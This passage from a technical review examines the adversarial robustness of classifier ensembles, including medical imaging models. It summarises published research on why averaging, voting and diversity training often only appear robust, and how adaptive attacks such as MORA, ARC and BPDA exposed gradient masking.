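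The advantage can reverse when the models are unequal. Suppose model A has a margin of 1 and a gradient length of 10, while B and C have margins of 1 and gradient lengths of 1, and all three gradients are orthogonal. A perturbation of 0.10 flips A, but flipping B or C takes 1.00. The average flips at 0.30, because A's steep gradient dominates it. To win the vote, the attacker has to flip A and one other model, which takes just over 1.00. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* points out that multiplying a model's output by a constant changes its margin but not its robustness. Dividing A's scores by 10 would therefore leave its predictions unchanged, but raise the perturbation needed to flip the average to 1.21. Anyone who averages raw scores should first check that they are on a similar scale.

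An average of linear scores is never easier to flip than the weakest member on an image that every member classifies correctly. This protection does not extend to a whole set of images. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) constructs a pair of linear classifiers whose average does worse under attack than either alone. This can happen if one model scores +2.0 on the first of two images and −1.9 on the second, and the other model does the reverse, where a positive score is correct. Each model is firmly right about one image, but their average is +0.05 on both, so a tiny perturbation can make it wrong about both.

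Voting also has a geometric advantage over averaging for linear models. Averaging linear scores gives another linear score, so the boundary between the two diagnoses is still a single flat one. *Ensemble Methods for Robust Support Vector Machines using Integer Programming* (2022) shows a two-dimensional example in which no single flat boundary classifies every perturbed point correctly, but a majority vote of three does. This advantage matters less for deep networks, which already have curved boundaries, but voting still helped them in one test. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020) reports 57.32% robust accuracy for a vote of three hardened networks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, compared with 54.86% for the best single network of the three. The same paper reports that earlier attempts to blend the members' probabilities or logits had failed to improve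 robustness.

Another argument for voting is based on how many models err rather than on distances. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) considers a Rashomon set, a collection of different models that perform about equally well on the same task. If an attack fools each model independently, the chance that it fools a majority falls exponentially as the number of models grows. An attack with a 30% chance of fooling each model fools the majority 22% of the time with three models, 16% with five and 8% with eleven. The paper proves similar bounds for models whose errors are weakly correlated.

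It is reasonable to assume that the models err independently if the attacker computes a perturbation without considering the ensemble, but not if the attacker has all the models and searches for a perturbation that makes them err together. Against the second kind of attacker, a majority vote of eleven linear models with orthogonal gradients increases the perturbation needed by a factor of √6, or about 2.4, which is a real gain but far from an exponential one.

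A system can also pick one of its models at random for each image. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, by Dbouk and Shanbhag, proves that PGD aimed at the models' average loss can miss perturbations that would fool such a system. In the three-model orthogonal example, a perturbation of 0.60 along the averaged gradient lowers each score by only 0.69 and fools no model. A perturbation of the same size aimed at one model alone would make the system wrong a third of the time.

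### How far the linear picture holds

Goodfellow and colleagues also used linearity to explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. They argued that models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a perturbation aligned with one model's weights also works on another.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found by contrast that perturbations transferred between five networks trained on ImageNet, even though the cosines between the networks' gradients were close to 0 for most images. They took 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly and moved each one a single long step along one network's gradient. Accuracy on the other networks fell to between 7% and 25%.

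The length of that step explains part of the puzzle. The typical change per pixel was about 23 grey levels out of 255. A more careful search could fool the network under attack with changes of less than 2 levels, but perturbations that small did not transfer well. In a linear approximation, an attack along one model's gradient has to go 1/ρ times as far to flip a second model as to flip the first. Since the step was more than 11 times as long as the first model required, a cosine ρ of about 0.09 would be enough for the attack to transfer, and many people would call that close to 0.

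Curvature probably accounts for much of the rest. A gradient describes a network only near one image, and Liu and colleagues observed that its direction changes greatly over larger distances. They also mapped the networks' answers on a plane around one photograph. The edges of the region with the correct answer lined up well across networks, although the gradients at the photograph did not. *TRS* (2021) proves that orthogonal gradients alone do not ensure low transfer. The models must also be smooth, meaning that their gradients change slowly between similar images.

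Gradient alignment still matters a great deal when experimenters control it. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes 16 pairs of small digit classifiers, eight trained to have parallel gradients and eight to have perpendicular ones. The median success rate of transferred attacks was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular pairs. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) also finds that attacks transfer less between less aligned models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Training methods such as the one in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) are designed to make the gradients less aligned.

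These results all concern attacks computed on one model and tried on another. An attacker with access to every member can follow the gradient of the whole ensemble and recompute it at each step. Liu and colleagues did this with groups of four ImageNet networks, changing pixels by about 17 levels. In each group, all four networks misclassified every image, and a fifth network, which the attack had not used, classified at most 6% of them correctly. The team did not look for the smallest perturbation that would fool the networks, so the experiment does not test the √K formula. It does show that an iterative attack could fool all four networks even though their gradients at the starting image were nearly orthogonal.

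### Shared adversarial directions

An attacker needs only one perturbation direction that works on every member of the ensemble. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured how many such directions two models have in common.

If the budget exceeds the minimum distance, perturbations in many directions besides the gradient can succeed. In the linear approximation, the number of mutually perpendicular directions that succeed is the square of the ratio of the budget to the minimum distance. A model that flips at 0.50 therefore has 36 such directions at a budget of 3. Tramèr and colleagues constructed these directions for one network, the source, and tried them on another, the target. They used two pairs of networks trained to read handwritten digits. One pair was fully connected, with every unit in a layer receiving every output of the layer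 before, and the other was convolutional, with networks that slide small filters across the image.

| Pair of networks | Directions that fooled the source | Directions that also fooled the target | Random mixtures that fooled the source | Random mixtures that fooled the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

The first two columns of results are averages per image. The fully connected networks shared more than half of the directions and the convolutional ones about 15%, but even two shared directions are more than an attacker needs. However, the attack budget was large enough for anyone to see the changes. An L2 distance of 5 on a 784-pixel image means a typical change of 0.18 per pixel on the 0-to-1 scale.

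The team also measured how far apart two models' boundaries lie along the same adversarial direction. For a pair of ordinary digit networks, the average distance from an image to the boundary was 1.64, and the gap between the two boundaries was 0.32. A perturbation about 20% longer than the minimum would therefore usually fool both. In the linear picture, this corresponds to a cosine of about 0.84, and averaging three such models would move the boundary out by just 6%. This is a rough estimate from a very simple task, but it suggests that an ensemble of similar models might gain little.

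Some perturbations can be computed from the data without a model. Tramèr and colleagues took images of the digits 3 and 7, calculated the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, and shifted each image along that difference towards the other class by an L2 distance of 4. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. All three models were vulnerable to some degree because they had learned from the same difference between the classes.

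Adversarial perturbations do not always transfer between models, though. In another experiment, the team added an artificial clue to the digits by giving two central pixels the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3. A linear model cannot use this clue, but a quadratic model, which can multiply pixels together, relied on it. Small perturbations could still fool each model, but those that fooled one did not fool the other. An attacker had to combine the two perturbations to fool both models. Models that use different evidence can therefore have different weaknesses, although the team had to alter the images to produce this difference.

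*Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) uses the idea of a shared direction to score ensembles by how far their members' gradients are misaligned. It adds that transfer is most dangerous when two models give the same wrong answer, because a disagreement between them could alert the defender. This warning is less useful in a system that chooses only between "pneumonia" and "healthy", because two models that are both wrong must give the same answer.

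### Predictive but fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that separately trained models have the same weak spots because those weak spots come from the data. Training rewards a model for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. The paper calls a pattern a robust feature if it still predicts the right label, on average, after the worst perturbation within the budget. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but a small perturbation can reverse what it indicates. In a set of chest X-rays, for example, a faint texture might accompany one diagnosis more often than another. Training would reward every model for using that texture, and an attacker who altered it would mislead all the models that relied on it.

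To test this, the team built training sets that look wrongly labelled. They perturbed each image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a different class they had chosen, then changed the label to that class. A picture labelled "cat" might still look like a dog to a person. They trained new networks from scratch on only these images and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

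When the new labels were random, the new networks reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. They should have learned nothing useful if adversarial perturbations were meaningless noise. In a harder version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, and accuracy was still 43.7%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% in the harder version. The harder version is more persuasive because, with random labels, a little information from the visible content can leak into the perturbed images, whereas in the harder version any such information would lower the score.

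In the same experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the wrongly labelled images, which they had made with a ResNet-50. Designs that learned more from these images were also more vulnerable to attacks transferred from a ResNet-50. This is consistent with transfer depending on models learning the same fragile features, though five designs is a small sample.

Fragile features are probably not the only cause of adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool a model without using any generally predictive pattern. Those perturbations do not transfer to other models, and a network trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary images. Averaging the predictions of an ensemble can cancel weaknesses peculiar to one model, but not a weakness that comes from a pattern every member has learned because it is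 predictive.

### Medical models with a common origin

Three ResNet-50 models are likely to share fragile features if they start from the same ImageNet weights and learn from the same X-rays. They may remain similar even if the training images come in a different order or the head starts from different weights. Shared fragile features would explain why ImageNet pretraining made attacks transfer better in Bortsova and colleagues' experiments on retinal photographs and X-rays.

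Newer results from pathology suggest that developing models separately does not stop attacks from transferring between them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, attacked seven large feature extractors for tissue images. They used 900 images and one of the extractors, UNI2-h, to compute a single noise pattern, then added it to new images. A classifier built on UNI2-h then chose the correct tissue type out of nine only 12.27% of the time, barely better than guessing. Accuracy also fell with two extractors from other developers that the attack had not used, from 96.42% to 48.69% with Prov-GigaPath and from 97.23% to 25.52% with Virchow2. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect.

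Wang and colleagues infer that the models have all learned to represent tissue in a similar way. That is plausible, but all seven are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how they relate, so the shared design may be partly responsible. The perturbation was also fairly large, at up to 20 grey levels if the scale runs to 255. Patterns computed on several extractors at once transferred more evenly to extractors outside the group but did less damage to each one inside it. The linear picture predicts this compromise, since a direction that works on many models is seldom the best direction for any one of them.

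This attack corrupts the features before any head uses them. Averaging the heads' predictions would not repair the features, and neither would concatenating features from several extractors that all respond to the same noise.

On everyday photographs, *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) finds that attacks transfer much less well from convolutional networks to vision transformers than in the opposite direction. If the same holds for medical images, an ensemble that mixes the two would gain more protection against an attacker whose substitute model is a convolutional network than against one who uses a transformer.

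The most recent comparison on medical images does not settle the question. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) tested how well perturbations computed for skin, tissue, retinal and chest X-ray images transferred between networks. Average success rates were 72.0% to 82.4% between different convolutional networks and 91.1% to 93.4% between different vision transformers. It did not test transfer from one family to the other. More seriously, all the networks had ImageNet weights and no training on the medical tasks. The success rate counts every image that a network misclassifies after the attack, and a network without that training would misclassify many images even without an attack. Consistent with this, success on the transformers had a correlation of only 0.01 with the size of the perturbation, even though the budgets ranged from 2/255 to 32/255.

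Akhtom, Singh and Chew (2024), in *Unveiling Hidden Variables in Adversarial Attack Transferability on Pre-Trained Models*, trained their networks to tell chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients from normal ones. They computed FGSM perturbations on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 0.05. Accuracy fell to 68.36% on that network and to 50.06% on an EfficientNet-B0, a different convolutional design. The EfficientNet classified every image as COVID-19, and was right about half the time because about half of the images came from COVID-19 patients. The greater damage to the EfficientNet may partly reflect a general distortion that pushed it towards one answer, rather than transfer of the attack. PGD also did less damage to the ResNet-50 than FGSM at every budget, which is a sign of a badly tuned attack.

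These experiments measured transfer rather than the angles between gradients, so they do not give a value of ρ for a medical ensemble. Even the best possible value would leave undefended models easy to attack. Ma and colleagues defeated almost every prediction of their medical models by changing each pixel by at most one grey level. If averaging multiplies the necessary change by √K, three models with unrelated gradients would raise it from one level to 1.7. Raising it to eight levels, a common test budget for photographs, would take 64 such models. If the gradients had a cosine of 0.5, and the L2 formula carried over, the necessary change would stay below 1.5 levels however many models the hospital added.

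## How an ensemble can appear robust without being so

By the linear formula, averaging eight undefended models with orthogonal gradients multiplies the perturbation an attacker needs by about 2.8. Most real models have more closely aligned gradients, so they gain less. Researchers have claimed much greater protection for many published ensembles, but several of these claims failed when others attacked the same ensembles more carefully. The original tests had missed perturbations within the budget that fooled the ensembles.

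Tests often miss adversarial examples because of gradient masking. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) use this term in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* when the gradient at an image does not usefully point towards the nearest adversarial examples. PGD then wanders or stalls without finding one, and the image counts as correctly classified. Combining models can cause gradient masking in several ways, often unintentionally.

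### Combining weak defences

If one weak defence stops some attacks and another stops others, using both might stop nearly all of them. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested this idea on three combinations. Earlier researchers had shown that the defences worked against a static adversary, who attacks the classifier as though it were undefended. He, Wei and colleagues used adaptive attacks instead.

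One combination, feature squeezing, runs a classifier on three versions of an image: the original, a copy with fewer colour levels, and a copy smoothed by a median filter. If the classifier's three sets of probabilities differ too much, the system rejects the image as adversarial. Its inventors reported 99.74% detection accuracy against static attacks, on a test set split evenly between ordinary and adversarial images.

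To get past the detector, He and colleagues needed images that the classifier would misread in the same way in all three versions. Reducing the number of pixel levels blocks the gradient, because a tiny change to a pixel usually rounds to the same level as before. They therefore computed gradients through only the other two versions, and kept an image only if it also passed the complete detector. This worked for every image they attacked.

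The next combination had one generalist network trained on all ten handwritten digits and 20 specialists, each trained on some of the digits. Disagreement among them was supposed to expose an attack. Ten specialists and the generalist can vote for any given wrong digit, so an attacker has to fool 11 networks at once. The attack by He and colleagues summed a penalty for each of the 11 into a single loss. It again succeeded on every image, with all 11 networks voting for the wrong digit.

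Finally, they joined three detectors that different teams had designed independently, and rejected an image if any of the three raised an alarm. An attacker who keeps the highest of the three detector scores below the alarm threshold has evaded them all, so that maximum went into the loss. The table gives the average L2 size of the successful perturbations:

| Combination | No defence | Colour reduction alone | Whole combination |
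|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing, digits | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Generalist and specialists, digits | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three detectors, CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

The combinations made attacks harder, but not by much. Eleven networks with equal margins and orthogonal gradients would have required a perturbation √11 (about 3.3) times as large as a single network. The actual increase was a factor of 1.8. On CIFAR-10, fooling the complete feature-squeezing detector took a smaller perturbation than fooling colour reduction alone. An image that passes the complete detector nearly always fools the colour-reduced copy too, so the search against colour reduction alone had probably missed smaller perturbations. A successful attack gives only an upper limit on the smallest perturbation that would work.

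The detectors also shared weaknesses. Perturbations that evaded one detector evaded the other two 51% and 92% of the time, although those aimed at a second detector transferred only 18% and 21% of the time.

### Members trained to fail differently

Later researchers trained the members of an ensemble to have different weaknesses. Three of their methods became standard test cases, all on CIFAR-10.

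ADP, introduced by Pang and colleagues in 2019, lets the members agree on the right class but makes them disagree about the wrong ones. During training, it rewards the ensemble when the members' lists of scores for the wrong classes are orthogonal. For a picture of a cat, one member might rank "dog" second and another "deer", so an attack that pushes the image towards "dog" would work better on the first than on the second. If a model has only two possible diagnoses, each image has only one wrong class, so ADP has nothing to vary.

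GAL, the method in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, penalises the cosine similarity between the members' gradients, which directly lowers ρ in the linear picture. DVERGE instead trains one member on perturbations that fool another, so that the members rely on different fragile features.

All three methods aim to reduce transfer, but judging them by computing perturbations on one member and trying them on the others can be badly misleading. Dbouk and Shanbhag ran this test on three DVERGE networks. Each network kept about 87% accuracy under perturbations computed on another member but lost all its accuracy under perturbations computed on itself.

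*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood et al., 2021) reports the same gap. Perturbations did not transfer readily between convolutional networks and vision transformers, and a simple ensemble of the two was very robust to black-box attacks but failed against a white-box attack that combined the gradients of both networks. A sound evaluation therefore computes the perturbation on all the members together and tests it on the complete system. Transfer results are still worth reporting, but only as evidence about an attacker who lacks access to some of the members.

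### Too few steps

An attack on the complete ensemble can still fail because it stops too early. With a budget of 0.01 and a step size of 0.001, five steps can move a pixel by only half the budget. Even when the steps are large enough to reach the full budget, the ensemble's loss may be so irregular that PGD needs hundreds of steps.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* includes ADP among the thirteen defences it breaks. The team classes ADP as a case where the evaluators needed a better attack algorithm or better settings, such as more steps or restarts. Two of the other twelve defences were also ensembles. One, EMPIR, makes its members differ by rounding their internal numbers very coarsely. In the other, each member makes yes-or-no decisions, and an error-correcting code combines them into a class.

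Nearly all the teams that proposed these thirteen defences had already tried an adaptive attack, but they had often reused one that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The stronger attacks were simpler than the originals and needed no new techniques. Most of the defences turned out to be no more robust than an undefended model. All but one of the teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining team did not reply.

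If an attack uses too few steps, the remedy is to add steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling, and to publish the whole curve. But more steps help only if the gradient is useful for finding adversarial examples.

### Gradients that vanish or conflict

Most of these ensembles average the members' probabilities, which can make a confident member's gradient too small for an attack to use. Suppose an ensemble of three models chooses between two diagnoses, and its members favour the right one by logit gaps of 1, 10 and 20. The probability p that a member gives to the right diagnosis changes with its gap at a rate of p(1 − p). This is about 0.2 for the first member, 0.00005 for the second and 0.000000002 for the third. PGD on the averaged probability therefore follows the first member's gradient almost exclusively. Once that member is confidently wrong, none of the three has a useful gradient,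 and the attack stalls. The average probability of the right diagnosis is still about 0.67, so the ensemble still answers correctly. Adding the logits instead would give every member the same weight.

The members' gradients can also conflict. If brightening a pixel pushes one member towards error and another away from it, the two effects largely cancel when PGD adds them, and the sign of the small remainder is a poor guide to how to change the pixel. Members that are already wrong can make this worse, because the attack may use part of its perturbation budget to make them more wrong. GAL trains members to have conflicting gradients, so it makes the ensemble harder to attack with PGD whether or not it removes the perturbations that would fool the ensemble.

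*MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) presents an attack designed for both problems. At each step, the attack calculates each member's margin, which is its logit for the right class minus its highest logit for a wrong one. It gives more weight to members whose margins strongly affect the ensemble's margin, and none to members that are already wrong. It then follows the gradient of a mixture of these weighted logits and the ensemble's own output, both rescaled so that high confidence does not shrink the gradient.

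They tested MORA on published ensembles of small ResNet networks, with an L∞ budget of 0.01. The table shows accuracy in per cent for ensembles that average probabilities. PGD had 500 steps in all, split into five runs from different starting points:

| Method and number of members | No attack | Claimed robust accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack | MORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP, 3 | 92.88 | 29.12 | 5.98 | 0.98 | 0.34 |
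| ADP, 8 | 93.48 | 20.20 | 9.22 | 3.94 | 1.32 |
| GAL, 3 | 89.41 | 19.48 | 8.13 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| GAL, 8 | 92.45 | 56.31 | 53.39 | 37.46 | 27.44 |
| DVERGE, 3 | 91.99 | 47.42 | 44.49 | 30.58 | 25.26 |
| DVERGE, 8 | 91.65 | 59.63 | 59.13 | 56.71 | 55.57 |

Ordinary PGD removed most of ADP's claimed robustness, which supports the view that the original test was weak. PGD barely reduced the accuracy of the eight-member GAL ensemble, but a version of MORA limited to the same 500 steps reduced it to 28.71%. Since both attacks took the same number of steps, PGD fell short because of the direction of its steps.

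At a budget of 0.01, the eight-member DVERGE ensemble lost only four points from its claimed accuracy, so some of the robustness from diversity training is real at that budget. But 0.01 is about a third of the 8/255 that researchers usually allow on CIFAR-10. Yu and colleagues report that the accuracy of most of the ensembles fell to zero or nearly zero within a budget of 0.02, about five grey levels.

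They also found that an attacker often doesn't need to fool most of the members. With eight members, fooling three was often enough when the ensemble averaged probabilities, and fooling two was often enough when it added logits. If one of three members gives the right diagnosis a probability of 0.02 and the other two give it 0.60, the average is 0.41, and the ensemble is wrong even though two of its members are right. Counting the members that survive an attack can therefore overestimate the ensemble's robustness.

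The rule for combining the outputs greatly affected the apparent robustness. The three-member ADP ensemble had a claimed robustness of 29.12% with averaged probabilities, but the same kind of test gave 3.44% when Yu and colleagues added the logits instead. Because the members were the same, this drop is strong evidence that averaging probabilities had hidden the gradient. Under MORA, adding logits gave the most robust DVERGE ensembles and voting the least robust, whatever the number of members. The earlier experiment in which voting helped used hardened networks and a different attack, so both results may be right.

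### Heads and votes with no gradient

A majority vote has no usable gradient, because the vote count stays the same as the pixels change until a member crosses its decision boundary, and then it jumps. In the MORA tests, the three-member ADP ensemble appeared to reach 41.62% accuracy under attack when it voted, but the true figure was at most 0.29%.

The same difficulty arises when a decision tree, or any other classifier that uses thresholds, replaces the usual head. A developer might train one on the joined features of several networks. Small changes to the features leave its answer unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, even though the underlying networks are as easy to disturb as before. Some designers have blocked gradients on purpose. k-Winners-Take-All, another of the thirteen broken defences, keeps only the largest numbers in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A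 tiny change to the image can alter which numbers are kept, making the output jump.

Evaluators can replace a component that has no useful gradient with a smooth approximation. Yu and colleagues did this for voting by dividing each member's logits by 0.1 before the softmax, which gives nearly all the probability to the member's preferred class but keeps a gradient. A related technique, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), runs the real system to get its answer and uses a smooth approximation only to calculate the gradient. For example, if a system rounds every pixel to black or white, the attacker can calculate the gradient as if the rounding had not happened.

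An attacker can also target the features and ignore the head. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes perturbing an image until its features match those of an ordinary image from another class. The paper uses this attack mainly against defences that try to detect adversarial examples, but it should work against any head that depends only on those features, because two images with the same features must get the same output. An evaluator of a feature-fusion system would have to match the features of all the extractors at once.

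Query attacks such as Square Attack provide a further check because they need no gradient. A perturbation found by any method counts as a success only if it fools the original system with the real vote or head in place.

### Choosing a member at random

Some ensembles pick one member at random for each image, which takes no more computing time than running a single model. This randomness interferes with PGD because each gradient may come from a different member. The standard correction, expectation over transformation (EoT), averages the gradient over many random draws. If the ensemble has only a few members, an evaluator can calculate the exact average.

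Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that even attacking the exact average loss can make an ensemble appear more robust than it is. When the members are linear, PGD on this loss amounts to attacking a blended classifier that may not be in the ensemble.

Their own attack, ARC, goes through the ensemble's members from the most to the least likely to be chosen. For each member, it estimates the nearest decision boundary and adds a step towards it to the perturbation built so far. It keeps the step only if the random ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise, so the loss plays no part in deciding which steps to keep.

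The ARC attack was tested on pairs of networks trained with a method that Pinot and colleagues introduced in 2020. The first network of each pair undergoes adversarial training, and the second learns from perturbations that fool the first. With ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and a perturbation budget of 8/255, the pair appeared to reach 61.10% robust accuracy under the PGD attack, compared with 45.66% for the first network alone. ARC reduced the pair's accuracy to 40.71%, so adding the second network had made the system less robust. Across five network designs and two ways of measuring perturbations, the pair was always less robust than the first network alone, and the most robust policy was to choose the first network every time.

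Running PGD with ten random restarts did not expose the problem. It slightly raised the apparent accuracy of the ResNet-20 pair, from 61.10% to 62.95%, because the restarts found perturbations that had a higher average loss but caused fewer misclassifications.

With one of the three DVERGE networks chosen at random with equal probability, accuracy fell from 43.36% under PGD to 14.88% under ARC, again at 8/255. If at least one of the three had been right on every image, accuracy would have been at least 33.3%. At 14.88%, all three must have been wrong on at least 55% of the images, although each had resisted most perturbations computed on the others.

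### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

The best-known recent defence of this kind is a self-ensemble, which attaches several classifiers to different layers of a single network. Its inventors, Fort and Lakshminarayanan, called it "Ensemble everything everywhere" and claimed robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes. They claimed higher figures with adversarial training. The version without adversarial training kept more than 90% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and needed only one pass through an ordinary convolutional network.

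The system first makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds random noise to each and stacks them into one input. Classifiers at several depths of the network then produce their own logits. A rule called CrossMax combines these logits in three operations:

1. For each layer, subtract its highest logit from all its logits, so that its favourite class scores 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer gives it.
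3. For each class, take the third-highest remaining score across the layers as the final score.

CrossMax is meant to prevent one layer from deciding the result. If an attacker drives a single layer to an extreme score for the wrong class, CrossMax discards that score. But it also discards most of the gradient information an attacker needs. Each final score depends on one selected layer and on the maxima subtracted earlier, and a small change to the image can change which layer is selected.

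The claims were more convincing than usual because the defence had withstood AutoAttack and the perturbations made against it looked meaningful. When the inventors started from a blank image and changed it without limit to raise the score for "cat", cat-like features appeared. An attack on an ordinary network usually produces what looks like noise, whereas many truly robust models give recognisable shapes. The result also suggested that the gradients worked, since the attack had used them to produce cat-like features.

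Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with the inventors' published code, without adversarial training, and measured 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. The paper's higher CIFAR-10 figure came from larger models and longer training, and those models were not public. They then strengthened the attack in stages, on 100 test images with a budget of 8/255. The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs:

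| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a version without CrossMax, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps and draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest single drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average while computing the perturbation. Transferred attacks are usually weaker than direct ones, but this one was stronger because the simplified system had usable gradients and the real one did not. A second attack, based on AutoAttack's self-adjusting form of PGD, gave similar results. When an image counted as correct only if both attacks failed, accuracy was 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100.

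The perturbations did look meaningful, but this was weak evidence of robustness. Robust models often have interpretable gradients, but so did ME-Net, an earlier defence that also proved only slightly robust. An attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation can follow the broad slope of the loss over a long distance, while an attack with a small budget is hindered by irregularities in the loss close to the original image. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image and found it full of sharp spikes, but it became much smoother when they switched off the randomness.

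They also checked whether the original attack could find adversarial examples known to exist. They retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, but the original attack found one in only 60% of cases. A developer can run this check before publishing a defence, and a result well below 100% means the attack is too weak to support any claim of robustness.

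An earlier version of the re-evaluation contained a bug that allowed perturbations ten times larger than the budget. The attack ran in several stages, and the code measured each stage's changes from the output of the previous stage instead of from the original image. Fort found the error, and Zhang and colleagues corrected their results. They now recommend saving the perturbed images to disk and checking them with a separate program against the original images and the original defence.

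### How AutoAttack can miss almost everything

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, built systems that looked robust in order to find out how wrong a standard test could be. They placed a small denoising network, the "front end", before an ordinary classifier. They trained only the front end on adversarial examples, very slowly and for at most one pass through the data. The front end barely changed the images and had no rounding or other obvious obstacle to gradients.

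On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 classifier with this front end had 91% clean accuracy and 88% under 50-step PGD. Square Attack, which does not use gradients, reduced its accuracy to 1%. To block that attack too, Boytsov and colleagues combined three such systems and had one, picked at random, produce each answer. Square Attack selects changes to the image by their effect on the output, and switching between systems can make a change look more or less effective than it is. Accuracy under Square Attack rose to 74%.

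The adaptive attack was simple. Because the front end left images almost unchanged, the team could ignore it when computing gradients and then test the resulting perturbations on the full system. These are their headline results for random ensembles of three, with a budget of 8/255 on the CIFAR collections and 4/255 on ImageNet:

| Data and classifiers behind the front ends | No attack | AutoAttack | Adaptive attack |
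|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 96% | 74% | 5% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary training | 86% | 54% | 3% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 82% | 63% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training at 2/255 | 94.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |

An ensemble of adversarially trained classifiers had 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but 18.2% under the adaptive attack. It kept a little real robustness, probably because of its adversarial training. The team's description of "virtually zero" robustness applies to the ensembles of ordinary classifiers, which had scored between 54% and 74% under AutoAttack.

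AutoAttack has a separate version for systems that use randomness, but that version contains only gradient attacks. A user who runs the standard version on a random ensemble gets a warning that Boytsov and colleagues consider easy to miss. They added Square Attack to the version for random systems, but the expanded version still failed to show that these ensembles were vulnerable.

AutoAttack failed against masking and randomness combined, but not against randomness alone. The team also built random ensembles from three very different hardened networks, without front ends. With networks trained at 2/255, the members averaged 30% accuracy when PGD attacked each one separately. The random ensemble appeared to have 64% accuracy under PGD, but only 29% under AutoAttack, which averages gradients over the random draws.

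### Warning signs

Accuracy should keep falling as the perturbation budget grows. At a budget of 1 on the 0-to-1 scale, an attacker can turn any image into any other, so every classifier should fail. The systems with front ends kept some accuracy at that budget, while the hardened networks without front ends lost theirs quickly. Plotting accuracy against budget takes little work, and a curve that levels off above zero shows that the attack is failing.

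An iterative attack such as PGD should cause at least as many misclassifications as a single-step attack such as FGSM. If it causes fewer, as it did in Akhtom and colleagues' experiment on COVID-19 X-rays, its settings may be wrong, or its later steps may be following gradients that don't help it find adversarial examples.

White-box attacks should be more effective than black-box attacks, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. The ResNet-18 with a front end showed the reverse, with 88% accuracy under PGD, a white-box attack, and 1% under Square Attack, a black-box attack. For comparison, Boytsov and colleagues attacked a normally hardened ResNet-18 with PGD, first using its real gradients and then using gradients estimated from queries. Accuracy was 42% with the real gradients and 53% with the estimates, which is the expected order.

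Other reversals are just as suspicious. More restarts should not make an attack look weaker, but they did against the random pairs. An attack transferred from a simplified copy should not beat a direct attack, but one did against CrossMax. A defence can also pass these checks and still be weak. For example, adding random choice to the front ends hid much of the difference between gradient attacks and Square Attack without making the system any more robust.

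These signs show only that a test is flawed. To measure the system's robustness, someone has to design a better attack for it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* compares this final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on test data that played no part in its development. Whenever the developers change the defence, even in response to the result, they need a new attack that accounts for the change.

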